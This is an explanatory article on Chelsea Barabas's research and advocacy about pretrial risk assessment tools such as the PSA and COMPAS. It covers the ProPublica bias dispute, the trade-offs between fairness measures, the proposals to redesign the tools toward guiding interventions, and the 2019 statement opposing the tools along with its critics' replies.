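# Chelsea Barabas on Reforming or Abandoning Criminal-Justice Risk Assessment Tools

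## Pretrial risk scores and the argument over COMPAS

Chelsea Barabas is a researcher on technology and criminal justice. She completed her PhD at the MIT Media Lab and is now a fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, according to the Social Science Research Council. Much of her work, often co-written, is about risk assessment tools, which are formulas that turn facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest. Many American courts consult these scores when they decide whom to hold in jail before trial. One question is whether researchers should improve the tools or abandon them.

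### Bail and the decision before trial

A person arrested in the United States is presumed innocent until convicted, but may wait for the outcome in jail. The first court hearing is the arraignment, which in California must generally take place within 48 hours of arrest, excluding Sundays and holidays. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), the judge can release the person on their own recognizance (a promise to come back, often with conditions such as check-ins or GPS tracking), set bail, or order detention if the person seems dangerous or unlikely to return.

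Bail is money or property that a defendant puts up as security for returning to court. Most people who post it go through a commercial bond company, which typically keeps 10 percent of the bail as its fee. On bail of $20,000, the fee is $2,000, which the family generally doesn't get back even if prosecutors never file charges. People who can't afford the fee often stay in jail until their case ends. The council cites a study by Megan Stevenson, who found that pretrial detention made conviction 13 percent more likely, largely because people pleaded guilty who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. Detention also lengthened jail and prison sentences by 42 percent.

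Under money bail, two people with the same charge and record can be treated differently because one of them has savings. Reformers wanted judges to look at risk instead. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a move from a "resource-based" to a "risk-based" approach. Courthouse News Service reported that Tani Cantil-Sakauye, then California's chief justice, wanted to replace money bail with a system "based on a defendant's risk to the public."

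The case for using a formula rather than a judge's own estimate of risk rests on research comparing statistical predictions with professional judgment. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp regard the question as settled in favor of statistics after more than 60 years of such research. The Judicial Council is more cautious, writing that validated tools "can improve" on unaided judgment.

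In practice, courts have mostly used risk scores alongside money bail instead of replacing it. Slides in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026) count 23 other states whose bail laws include pretrial risk assessment, and only three that have ended cash bail. Judges in all 58 California counties now receive risk scores and can still set bail, although *In re Humphrey*, a 2021 state supreme court ruling, requires them to consider what the defendant can pay.

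### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, paid for and gives away free. Its developers searched old court records for the facts that best predicted what people did while on release. The foundation reported in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that the data set had 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which now supports the tool's users, gives a figure of about 750,000 cases in *About the Public Safety Assessment*, with another 500,000 for an initial check.

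The developers chose nine factors, all drawn from age, the current case and court records, so nobody has to interview the defendant. Each of the tool's three outputs uses a different selection of factors, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists in full. The table below has eleven rows because two of them combine other factors.

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence flag |
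| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age at current arrest | | ✓ | |
| Current violent offense | | | ✓ |
| Current violent offense, and 20 or younger | | | ✓ |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | | ✓ | |
| Prior felony conviction | | ✓ | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Prior violent conviction | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Missed court date in past two years | ✓ | ✓ | |
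| Missed court date before that | ✓ | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | ✓ | |

Each factor carries points, with more points for factors that predicted the outcome more strongly. Software adds up the points separately for each outcome. It converts the totals for failure to appear and for new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. It converts the total for violent arrest into a yes-or-no violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results into one number or to calculate them by hand.

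The meaning of the scores depends on how the outcomes are defined. Failure to appear means the person missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or took a similar step. A new arrest includes a citation or summons, and it counts whether or not it leads to a conviction.

The Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025), a training deck for California probation staff, gives averages from the national data that show how much outcomes differ by score. Among people with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 89 percent missed no court date, compared with 65 percent of those with the highest. The difference is larger for new arrests, with 91 percent of people at score 1 staying free of arrest, 68 percent at score 4, and 47 percent at score 6. Violent arrests were rare even among flagged people, 92 percent of whom had none, compared with 98 percent of unflagged people.

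The PSA's scores are not recommendations, so before a court starts using the tool, local officials have to write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. A low pair of scores might be matched with a court-date reminder, and a high pair with frequent check-ins. The judge sees the scores and the suggested conditions, hears the lawyers, and is free to decide otherwise.

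This leaves a lot to local choice. Kern and Glenn counties in California both use the PSA. Kern reserves its 20 pretrial GPS units for people at highest risk, while Glenn releases people on their own recognizance and increases monitoring only if they break the conditions. Someone with a high score could therefore be released with GPS monitoring in Kern but without it in Glenn.

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, and courts across the country run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The Judicial Council of California reported in April 2026 that 37 of the state's 58 counties used the PSA or were moving to it, and that programs across the state, using the PSA and other tools, had produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. The counties said they chose the PSA because it needs no interview and saves staff time.

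### What ProPublica found

The best-known dispute over risk scores was about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of the company Northpointe. Its scores came from 137 questions on education, employment and other matters, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. The PSA's point system is public, but Northpointe kept its calculations secret. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* noted this secrecy in May 2016 and accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants.

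ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, limited the data to people awaiting trial, and matched them by name and birth date to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or higher, which Northpointe labeled medium or high, as predictions of rearrest, then checked who was arrested again within two years.

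Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, with 48 percent of those rearrested having a low score, compared with 28 percent of rearrested Black defendants.

Flores and colleagues replied within months, using ProPublica's own files. They tested for calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest whatever their group. COMPAS did quite well by that standard. If anything, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same label: 35 percent versus 29 percent at low risk, 56 versus 53 at medium risk, and 75 versus 73 at high risk.

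They also complained that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, but the disparity grew to about three to one when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions. Their other objection was that Northpointe had designed the COMPAS recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, so ProPublica shouldn't have tested them on people awaiting trial. This seems right, but Broward County was giving those scales to people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county as to the reporters.

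*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the data files included too many rearrested people, which inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error barely changed the false positive rates. This kind of error has a larger effect on the rearrest rates at each risk level, so the percentages that Flores and colleagues calculated from the same files are probably somewhat too high.

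Both sides also cited a measure of overall accuracy, the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. ProPublica calculated a close relative of the AUC, called concordance, and got 0.66 for the ten-point score. Northpointe got 0.68 in its own study, and quoted a rule of thumb that accuracy is satisfactory from 0.70 up. When calculated from the three risk labels instead of the ten-point score, concordance was almost identical for white and Black defendants, at 0.625 and 0.623. False positive rates can still differ greatly between groups with equal concordance, because concordance measures how well a tool ranks people within a group, not how many of them score above the cutoff.

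### Why both sides' numbers can be right

Suppose a tool marks some people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people are later rearrested, and in group B, 300 are. In both groups, the tool marks as high risk 60 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it marks are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
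| Rearrested and marked | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone marked | 500 | 300 |
| Marked but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The mark means the same thing in both groups, and yet a person in group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get it. The formula behind the table shows where the gap comes from. Write *p* for the share of a group that is rearrested, *t* for the share of those people whom the tool catches, and *v* for the share of marked people who are rearrested. Then

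false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*

With *t* and *v* both at 0.6, the last two terms multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The groups differ only in *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17 percent with *v* still at 0.6, the tool would have to flag only about 129 of the group's 500 rearrested people instead of 300.

Strictly, this tool is only half calibrated, because among people it does not mark, 40 percent are rearrested in group A and 17 percent in group B. But a fully calibrated tool can also have unequal false positive rates. If "high" means a 60 percent chance of rearrest and "low" a 20 percent chance in both groups, the tool has to label 750 people high in group A and 250 in group B to match each group's total rearrests. The false positive rates are then 60 percent (300/500) in group A and 14 percent (100/700)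 in group B, a larger gap than before.

The same conditions held in Broward County. By ProPublica's count, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again within two years.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved the general result that risk scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal rearrest rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The scores must be calibrated in each group, people who are not rearrested must have the same average score across groups, and so must people who are rearrested. Barabas and colleagues described this more loosely as a conflict between accuracy and parity, and thought the whole exchange mistook the purpose of risk assessment.

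The theorem doesn't settle which condition a court should care about. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the tool looks very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly classes as future criminals. This argument has some force, because a high score gives a judge a reason to keep someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, and the score's average accuracy is little comfort to that person. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that equal false positive rates are a measure of fairness at all. The formula gives that view some support, since a group's false positive rate can change when its rearrest rate changes, even if the tool catches the same share of rearrested people and its high-risk label is just as reliable.

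But calibration is a weak guarantee too. A tool that gave everyone in group A a 50 percent risk and everyone in group B a 30 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates, even though it based each person's score only on their group.

The same arithmetic applies to the PSA. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that it predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups, but its false positive rates will probably differ between groups that have different arrest rates on release.

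## 2017 to 2018: redesigning risk assessment to guide intervention

On October 27, 2017, the Massachusetts Senate passed a criminal justice bill that would have required courts to use a risk assessment tool before trial. About two weeks later, Barabas, then a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, and ten other Harvard and MIT researchers wrote *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They wrote that such tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and could sometimes lead to better outcomes than current practice. But they objected that the bill gave few details and had only one sentence on removing bias.

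### The Massachusetts letters

The signatories wanted the state to settle those details before any court bought or built a tool. In their view, legislators should choose fairness measures and decide how to handle "proxy variables," facts such as housing or employment status that reveal a lot about race and class. Each jurisdiction should check the tool's predictions against what its own defendants later did, and an independent group should oversee this validation. Researchers should also regularly compare error rates by race and gender.

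The signatories also asked for separate scores for separate risks, so that a judge could distinguish a defendant who may miss court because of mental illness from one who may commit a violent crime. The PSA already separates its outcomes, but they thought most pretrial tools did this badly.

They leaned towards public development of the tools, citing electronic voting as a warning. After the disputed election of 2000, many local governments bought voting machines from private vendors. Nearly twenty years later, those governments were stuck with unreliable equipment, and some vendors used intellectual property claims to obstruct audits.

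The signatories asked that judges receive regularly updated guidance on which release conditions, such as electronic monitoring or weekly meetings, research had shown to lower which risks. This request fits the work that Barabas published next.

Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic announced a second letter on February 11, 2018, in *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators*. A committee was then reconciling the Senate bill with a House version, and both had provisions on risk assessment tools. In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues advised against "a mandate in favor of adoption." They argued that the tools were changing quickly, that nobody knew much about their effects, and that institutional inertia might keep courts using a tool they had come to regret. This was firmer than the first letter, which had asked for study "ideally" before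 a mandate, or at least before the state chose a particular tool. The second letter still advised waiting, and outright opposition came in 2019.

The legislature did wait, and its 2018 law set up a commission to study the question. The Massachusetts bail reform special commission's *Final Report* (2019) recommended against the tools "at this time." The commission noted that judges were jailing only about 9 percent of defendants before trial and 86 percent of those released made all their court dates, so a tool had little to improve. It also worried about bias in arrest data.

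The letters may have had little to do with this. State senator Brownsberger's (2017) *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package*, rewritten after the bill passed, attributes the Senate's retreat from its larger bail plan to steady criticism from people senators had expected to support it, and doesn't mention the letters.

### From prediction to diagnosis

Barabas and four of her fellow signatories set out their alternative in *Interventions over Predictions*, a paper for a conference on February 23 and 24, 2018. They argued that the dispute over COMPAS had skipped the main question of why courts wanted the scores.

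To show that prediction was not the only possible purpose, Barabas and colleagues divided the history of the tools into four generations:

- From the 1920s, trained professionals worked through a standard list of items to find suitable treatment for offenders. They had no statistical check on their conclusions.
- In the 1970s, after critics attacked those evaluations as subjective and inaccurate, developers turned to statistics and to facts such as age and criminal record. These facts predict well, but no program can change them.
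- From the 1980s, developers added "criminogenic needs," such as unemployment and drug use. Many of these predicted less well, but officials could do something about them.
- By the 1990s, tools also covered traits such as self-esteem and psychological disorders, which might affect how a person responds to treatment.

Under this scheme, the PSA goes back to the approach of the 1970s, since it relies on the same kind of fixed facts. Barabas and her co-authors thought that a judge can use such a tool to decide whom not to release but can learn little from it about what would help.

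They also thought it could make things worse. People who are jailed can lose their jobs, and their family ties can weaken. This makes later crime more likely, which a tool based on criminal records then counts against them. With the PSA, for example, a conviction that resulted from pretrial detention would add points to the new-arrest score. So if two people behave identically but a judge detains only one of them, that person could well have the higher score next time.

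Their larger claim, that predictive tools fuel mass incarceration, has weaker support. They point out that incarceration rose sharply as standardized decision-making spread after the 1970s. But this is only a correlation, and they themselves note that new sentencing rules arrived in the same period.

### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

Most risk assessment tools are built with regression, a method that weights a set of facts to match past outcomes as closely as possible. Regression can show that people with prior arrests are more likely to be arrested again without showing why. This doesn't matter for forecasting, but it becomes a problem when officials treat the predictive facts as things to fix.

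Barabas and her co-authors use an example from Prins and Reich's *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?* (2018) to show how a factor can predict rearrest without causing it. Heavy policing leads to more rearrests and also makes people resent the police, so resentment predicts rearrest even though policing causes both.

A hypothetical example with 2,000 defendants, half of them from heavily policed neighborhoods, illustrates this. In those neighborhoods, 80 percent of defendants are hostile to the police, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. Police rearrest 50 percent of defendants from the heavily policed neighborhoods and 20 percent of the others, regardless of their attitudes.

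| | Hostile | Not hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavily policed | 400 rearrests among 800 people | 100 among 200 |
| Other neighborhoods | 40 among 200 | 160 among 800 |
| Total | 440 among 1,000 (44%) | 260 among 1,000 (26%) |

A program that cured everyone's hostility would leave the total at 700 rearrests, even though hostile people's much higher rearrest rate makes hostility look like an excellent target for treatment. The total would fall to 400 if police treated the first set of neighborhoods like the others.

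Judging by the table, Barabas and her co-authors also seem to blame regression too much. Within each type of neighborhood, hostile and non-hostile people have the same rearrest rate, so a regression that included the level of policing would give hostility no weight. The mistake comes from leaving out policing. Researchers often use regression to study causes when they have thought about which variables to include. The criticism applies more to how developers build these tools than to regression itself. Developers keep whatever variables improve the prediction, and a questionnaire can measure a defendant's attitudes much more easily than the number of patrols on their street.

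Prins and Reich also raise a problem that is harder to fix with a better regression. If nearly everyone in the data is poor, poverty can't help a tool distinguish one defendant from another, even if it is a major cause of crime. A developer who looks only for differences among defendants will tend to find personal failings and miss the causes defendants share. Barabas and her co-authors add that causes can differ between groups. Critics of the LSI-R, a widely used tool, found that its factors reflected male offenders and overlooked childhood sexual abuse, a well-documented route into crime for women.

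### Testing interventions

The proposed remedy was causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what an intervention changes. Researchers would use machine learning only at the start, to search for facts that predict rearrest. They would then use those facts to form hypotheses about what might help and when, and test them.

Such a test estimates how much a program lowers a person's chance of rearrest, which is the chance without the program minus the chance with it. A risk score gives roughly the chance without it. Suppose one defendant has a 60 percent risk that a program wouldn't change, while another has a 30 percent risk that it would lower to 20. A court that sorted people by risk would give the place to the first defendant, whom the program wouldn't help.

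Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the program. A randomized trial addresses this by assigning people to the two conditions by chance, so that the groups are alike on average and a difference in outcomes reflects the program. Where a trial isn't possible, researchers can match people who received a program with similar people who didn't, but this is weaker evidence because matching can only balance recorded characteristics. Barabas and her co-authors cite a Florida matching study in which electronic monitoring reduced new crimes, with the smallest reduction among violent offenders.

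Their example of a trial is from Philadelphia, where the probation department wanted to know whether it could safely supervise low-risk people less. Ahlman and Kurtz (2008), in *The APPD Randomized Controlled Trial in Low Risk Supervision*, reported the results for 1,559 people on probation or parole. The department moved the low-intensity group to two officers, who each supervised about 400 people and scheduled one office visit and one phone call with each person every six months. The group sizes below come from CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a US Justice Department summary.

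| Over one year | Low-intensity | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 800 | 759 |
| Average office contacts per three months | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Scheduled for a drug test | 15% | 38% |
| Arrested | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| Arrested for a serious offense | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Warrant for absconding | 7.6% | 11.7% |

Neither difference in arrests was statistically significant. The drop in warrants was, but people with fewer appointments also have fewer to miss.

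Barabas and her co-authors misreported this result, writing that low-intensity supervision was more effective than high-intensity supervision at reducing new crime. The low-intensity group had slightly more arrests, and the comparison was with ordinary supervision, not an intensive kind. The trial supports the more modest conclusion that the extra supervision had no detectable benefit, though it does not rule one out. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer arrests under low-intensity supervision to about 4 points more. About 18 percent of the low-intensity group were ineligible for the lighter supervision, which would have made any real effect look smaller.

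The trial is also an awkward example because it depended on prediction. The department chose participants with a machine learning model that forecast who would not face a serious charge within two years, and it planned to spend the saved resources on high-risk people. In *The effects of low-intensity supervision for lower-risk probationers*, Barnes, Hyatt and Ahlman later recommended combining light supervision with "valid and reliable risk forecasting." In Philadelphia, the forecast identified a low-risk group and the trial tested lighter supervision on that group. Using both methods this way is reasonable, and it makes a choice between interventions and predictions look unnecessary.

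### Fairness when a tool directs treatment

Barabas and her co-authors thought that debates about fairness measures ended in "conceptual cul-de-sacs" because both sides assumed the tools should predict. They had a point, because if detention makes people more likely to commit crimes later, equal false positive rates won't prevent that. But changing the tools' purpose from prediction to guiding intervention doesn't solve the fairness problem.

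A tool that directs treatment can send people to programs they don't need, or withhold help from people who would benefit, and either error can be more common in one group. A therapy tested mostly on white men might do nothing for Black women. Officials who judged it by rearrests could also mistake heavy policing for a failure of treatment. The 2017 letter asked for tests of error rates by race and gender, and the five people who wrote *Interventions over Predictions* had all signed it. The paper's argument from purpose is compatible with the letter if it means that fairness measures are not enough, but it is wrong if it means that courts can do without them.

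The checks may even be harder for a treatment tool. Researchers can check a forecast by waiting to see whether a released person is rearrested, but they never learn what would have happened to a treated person without the treatment. They therefore need a trial large enough to estimate the effect in each group. In Philadelphia, about 48 percent of the participants were African American. For them alone, the margin of error on the difference in arrests would have been about 5 percentage points either way, too wide to rule out a serious harm.

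### Assessing people before trial

Under the proposal, officials would still assess each defendant, and Barabas and her co-authors wanted them to do so "at all stages," including before trial. They described the pretrial decision as a "moment of intervention," when a judge should ask what conditions would lower a person's specific risks.

This makes sense for conditions of release, but less for detention itself. Someone in jail can't skip court, so detention lowers the chance of a missed court date from what it would have been on release to about zero. A failure-to-appear score is meant to estimate the size of that benefit. Causal research is needed to estimate the harms of detention, such as lost jobs, extra convictions and later crime. A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs both estimates.

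Another concern is that people awaiting trial are presumed innocent, whereas people on probation have been convicted, which gives the state some grounds for ordering therapy or supervision. The Massachusetts Senate planned to offer rehabilitative services before trial. Brownsberger explains that legislators cut the plan back to court-date reminders and programs to reduce detention because the original seemed to interfere too much in the lives of unconvicted people. A diagnostic tool could easily lead to similar interference, since the more needs it finds, the more conditions a judge has reason to impose.

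Barabas and her co-authors acknowledge that trials are difficult to run. They cite a survey in which only 16 percent of evaluations of criminal justice interventions were randomized. Corrections departments are short of money, lawyers have resisted experiments, and some researchers think it wrong to put vulnerable people in a control group. In response, Barabas and her co-authors point to medicine, where regulators require trials of new drugs and ethics boards protect the participants. If a trial would still be unethical or impractical, they would use observational data instead.

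The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient can usually turn down a drug trial without consequences, while a defendant may worry that refusing will annoy the judge. But when a court already imposes an untested condition, as Philadelphia did with frequent office visits, randomly relieving some people of it seems ethically easier to defend than imposing it on everyone indefinitely.

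More fundamentally, experiments on defendants can test only what officials can assign to them. Barabas and her co-authors wanted to find the social and structural causes of crime, but the interventions they discuss are mostly therapy, supervision and monitoring. In their own policing example, changing what the police do would reduce rearrests. Researchers could test that by varying patrols across neighborhoods, without assessing any defendants.

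## 2019: opposing pretrial tools, and their defenders' replies

In the summer of 2019, 27 researchers called pretrial risk assessment tools technically flawed and urged courts to pursue other reforms. Barabas, Dinakar and Colin Doyle, a staff attorney at Harvard Law School, presented the statement on the MIT Media Lab's website. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists submissions of the statement to California, Los Angeles and Missouri. The copy sent to an Illinois court commission on June 30, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), has only 18 names, including those of the AI researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru.

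In early 2018, Barabas and her co-authors advised Massachusetts to wait and proposed tools that would help courts choose interventions. In 2019, they and the other signatories wrote that the technical problems "cannot be resolved." They still objected to single scores that combine different risks, but they no longer suggested building a better tool.

The Illinois copy doesn't specify the other reforms. In a New York Times article on July 17, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle called for broader social policies and investment in communities. They also argued that judges jail too many people because they fear releasing someone who then does something horrible, and that risk scores can make this fear look scientific.

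Two days later, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied in the legal news service Law360 with *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. The three, a psychologist who had developed risk assessment tools, a law professor and a computer scientist, accused the signatories of several inaccuracies. They seem right to correct one claim, that most tools are proprietary, because most of the widely used pretrial tools, including the PSA, have published scoring rules.

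### Outcomes that do not match the law

A judge deciding on release is supposed to consider whether the defendant will flee or seriously harm someone. The signatories objected that the tools predict something broader. Many combine missed court dates and new arrests into one "pretrial failure" score. Colorado's tool counted any new criminal filing as a danger to public safety, including filings for traffic stops and municipal offenses.

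Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin answered that many tools, including the PSA, assess flight risk and danger separately. They also considered the use of arrests a problem with the studies rather than the tools, and said researchers could solve it by testing scores against other indicators of crime.

The first answer is only partly correct. The PSA does separate missed court dates from arrests, but someone who misses a hearing because of a work shift hasn't fled. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites national data in which only 3 percent of people released on felony charges missed court and were still missing a year later. The second answer leaves out the fact that developers also fit the tools to past arrests, so a court concerned with an outcome other than arrest may need a new tool as well as a new study.

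To fix the mismatch, courts could record why people miss hearings, and developers could fit a tool to actual flight. But flight is much rarer than a missed hearing, and rare events are hard to predict.

### Rare violence

For violent crime, the signatories used the PSA's own development data, in which police arrested 8 percent of flagged people and 2 percent of unflagged people for a violent crime before trial. Those percentages don't show how many people the tool flags, so the table's figure of 100 out of 1,000 is an assumption.

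| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Arrested for violence | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not arrested for violence | 92 | 882 | 974 |

A forecaster who predicted "no violence" for everyone would be right about 974 people. One who treated the flag as a prediction of violence would be right about 890 (the 8 flagged people police arrested and the 882 unflagged people they didn't). The signatories' conclusion that the tools "sacrifice accuracy" is true in this sense.

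But accuracy is a poor standard for rare events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call it coarse and often misleading for this reason in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms. The forecaster with 974 correct answers misses all 26 violent arrests and gives a judge no information about who is more dangerous. The flag marks a raised chance of violence, and flagged people do have four times the risk of the others. This ratio doesn't depend on assuming that the tool flags 100 people.

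Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin relied on this point, writing that the tools estimate "relative risk, not absolute risk" and that researchers therefore test how well the tools rank people. That is a good defense of using the flag to decide who gets closer attention, but a weak one of using it to decide whom to jail, because a judge needs to know how likely the harm is before taking away someone's liberty. If the court in the example detained everyone with a flag, it would prevent at most 8 violent arrests and jail 92 people whom police would not have arrested for violence. The other 18 violent arrests would still happen.

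Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows how far the tools are from doing better. The likelihood ratio is the share of future violent arrestees whom a tool flags, divided by the share of everyone else whom it flags. In the table these shares are 8/26, or 31 percent, and 92/974, or 9 percent, so the ratio is about 3.3. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the ratio must be at least

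(1 − *p*)/*p*

where *p* is the share of all defendants whom police arrest for violence. With *p* at 2.6 percent, the tool would need a ratio of about 37. Pollanen puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores can't close the gap, because it leaves people in the same order.

This strongly supports the signatories on violence, at least for tools that rely on criminal records. Their claim that misleading labels lead judges to overestimate violence is less certain. They cited an experiment in which participants guessed more than twice the true rate of reoffending for people labeled moderate-high risk, but the experiment concerned decisions about sexually violent predators, not bail. Courts could also reduce this problem without abandoning the tools, for example by printing on each report how often the flag is correct, as Pollanen suggests.

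Local results differ from the development data. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* gives violent arrest rates of 10.2 percent for flagged people and 3.6 percent for others in Harris County, Texas, a ratio of about three. In Cook County, Illinois, according to the news site The Intercept, 99 percent of released defendants whom the PSA rated high risk had no new violent charge, almost the same share as among lower-risk defendants, so a court there would learn very little about violence from the rating.

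### Uncertainty about one person

The signatories' most sweeping technical claim was that no tool can distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Citing a 2013 article by Stephen Hart and David Cooke, they wrote that models can predict an individual's risk only within very wide ranges, such as 20 to 60 percent. They argued that because nearly everyone's range overlaps with everyone else's, nobody can separate low-risk people from high-risk people.

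This argument seems to confuse two kinds of uncertainty. One concerns the rate of violence among people with the same score, and researchers can estimate that rate closely with enough cases. Suppose police arrest 80 of 1,000 flagged people for violence, and 180 of 9,000 unflagged people. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 6 to 10 percent for flagged people and 1.7 to 2.3 percent for unflagged people, so they don't overlap.

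The other kind of uncertainty is about what a particular person will do. More data on the same nine factors won't reveal which 8 of the 100 flagged people in the table will commit a violent crime. Some of the 100 surely have a much lower risk than 8 percent for reasons the tool doesn't measure, such as a supportive family or a new job. But there can be a real difference in risk between groups even when we can't predict what each person will do. Insurers, for example, can tell that some drivers are riskier without knowing which ones will crash.

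Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin instead replied that uncertainty is large over short periods but smaller over long ones, and that short-term and long-term risk are closely related, so researchers can still rank people. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a judge who needs the probability of violence in the next few months. Without a score, though, the same judge would face at least as much uncertainty.

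So the signatories had a good argument against treating an 8 percent group rate as knowledge about an individual, but not for claiming that the tools can't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people at all.

### Biased records

The signatories' last main argument was that the criminal records used as data measure official behavior as well as crime, because police and courts treat Black and Latino people more harshly for the same conduct. One study they cited found that Black people were 83 percent more likely than white people to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235 percent more likely at 27, despite similar rates of use. Records also miss a lot of crime, since fewer than half of reported violent crimes lead to an arrest.

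Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin replied that most tools, including the PSA, don't rely on arrest records. This is true of most of the information in a PSA score, which counts past convictions rather than past arrests. But the signatories had complained about charges, convictions and sentences too. The PSA also adds points if another charge was pending when police made the new arrest. The Pretrial Justice Institute's November 2020 paper cites a San Francisco study in which cases took an average of 90 days for Black defendants and 77.5 for white defendants. Longer cases leave more time for a second arrest while the first charge is pending.

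The reply also doesn't apply to the outcome the tool predicts. Developers built the PSA to predict new arrests, and researchers test it against new arrests. Suppose 20 percent of defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense while awaiting trial, but police catch half of the offenders in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates would be 10 and 5 percent. A tool that matched these rates perfectly would rate the first group as twice as risky, and researchers who checked it against arrests would find the rating accurate.

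Heavy policing can also make the flag less reliable. Pollanen models two groups with the same 3 percent rate of violence and a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as earlier convictions. Among nonviolent people, each marker appears in 15 percent of the less policed group and 35 percent of the more policed group. The flag is then correct for 64 percent of the people it flags in the less policed group and 11 percent in the more policed group. Pollanen chose these inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

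The signatories wrote that there are "no technical fixes," but researchers could check the scores against convictions or defendants' own reports of crime. Convictions begin with arrests, so using them would remove only part of the distortion, and self-reports have their own errors. Missed court dates depend less than arrests do on where police patrol. A validation study in Kentucky found that Black defendants had lower PSA scores than white defendants who missed court at the same rate. The bias therefore doesn't always run in the direction the signatories feared, although poverty can affect missed hearings too.

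Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin's better argument was that a biased tool could still be an improvement if judges are more biased without it. Judges look at criminal history anyway, and they can see a defendant's race. But this argument depends on what happens when courts adopt a tool, and neither the statement nor the reply included strong evidence on that.

### Arnold Ventures and the Pretrial Justice Institute

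The PSA's funder, then called the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), had answered a coalition of civil rights groups by reaffirming risk assessment tools' "valuable role" in reducing unjust detention. As Arnold Ventures, it conceded in *Risk Assessments, When Paired with Appropriate Policies, Can Contribute Significantly* (2019), dated the day after the Illinois submission, that over-policing had skewed criminal justice data. It argued that a tool alone is "not the answer," but that one paired with policies favoring release can safely reduce jailing without increasing racial disparities.

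A Center for Court Innovation study that applied a hypothetical tool to more than 175,000 New York City defendants prompted the exchange. Both sides found support in it. Arnold Ventures emphasized that targeted use of a tool could reduce both detention and racial disparities. The Pretrial Justice Institute later cited the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, the tool would have rated 23 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants as high risk.

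Arnold Ventures has said less about the tools recently. Its November 2025 summary of criminal justice work (Arnold Ventures, 2025) supports reducing pretrial detention "while keeping high-risk defendants off the streets" and doesn't mention the PSA. This isn't evidence that the organization has changed its mind. Its undated page *Bail Reform* still includes risk assessment among possible reforms, and it helped pay for a study of the PSA that appeared in June 2026.

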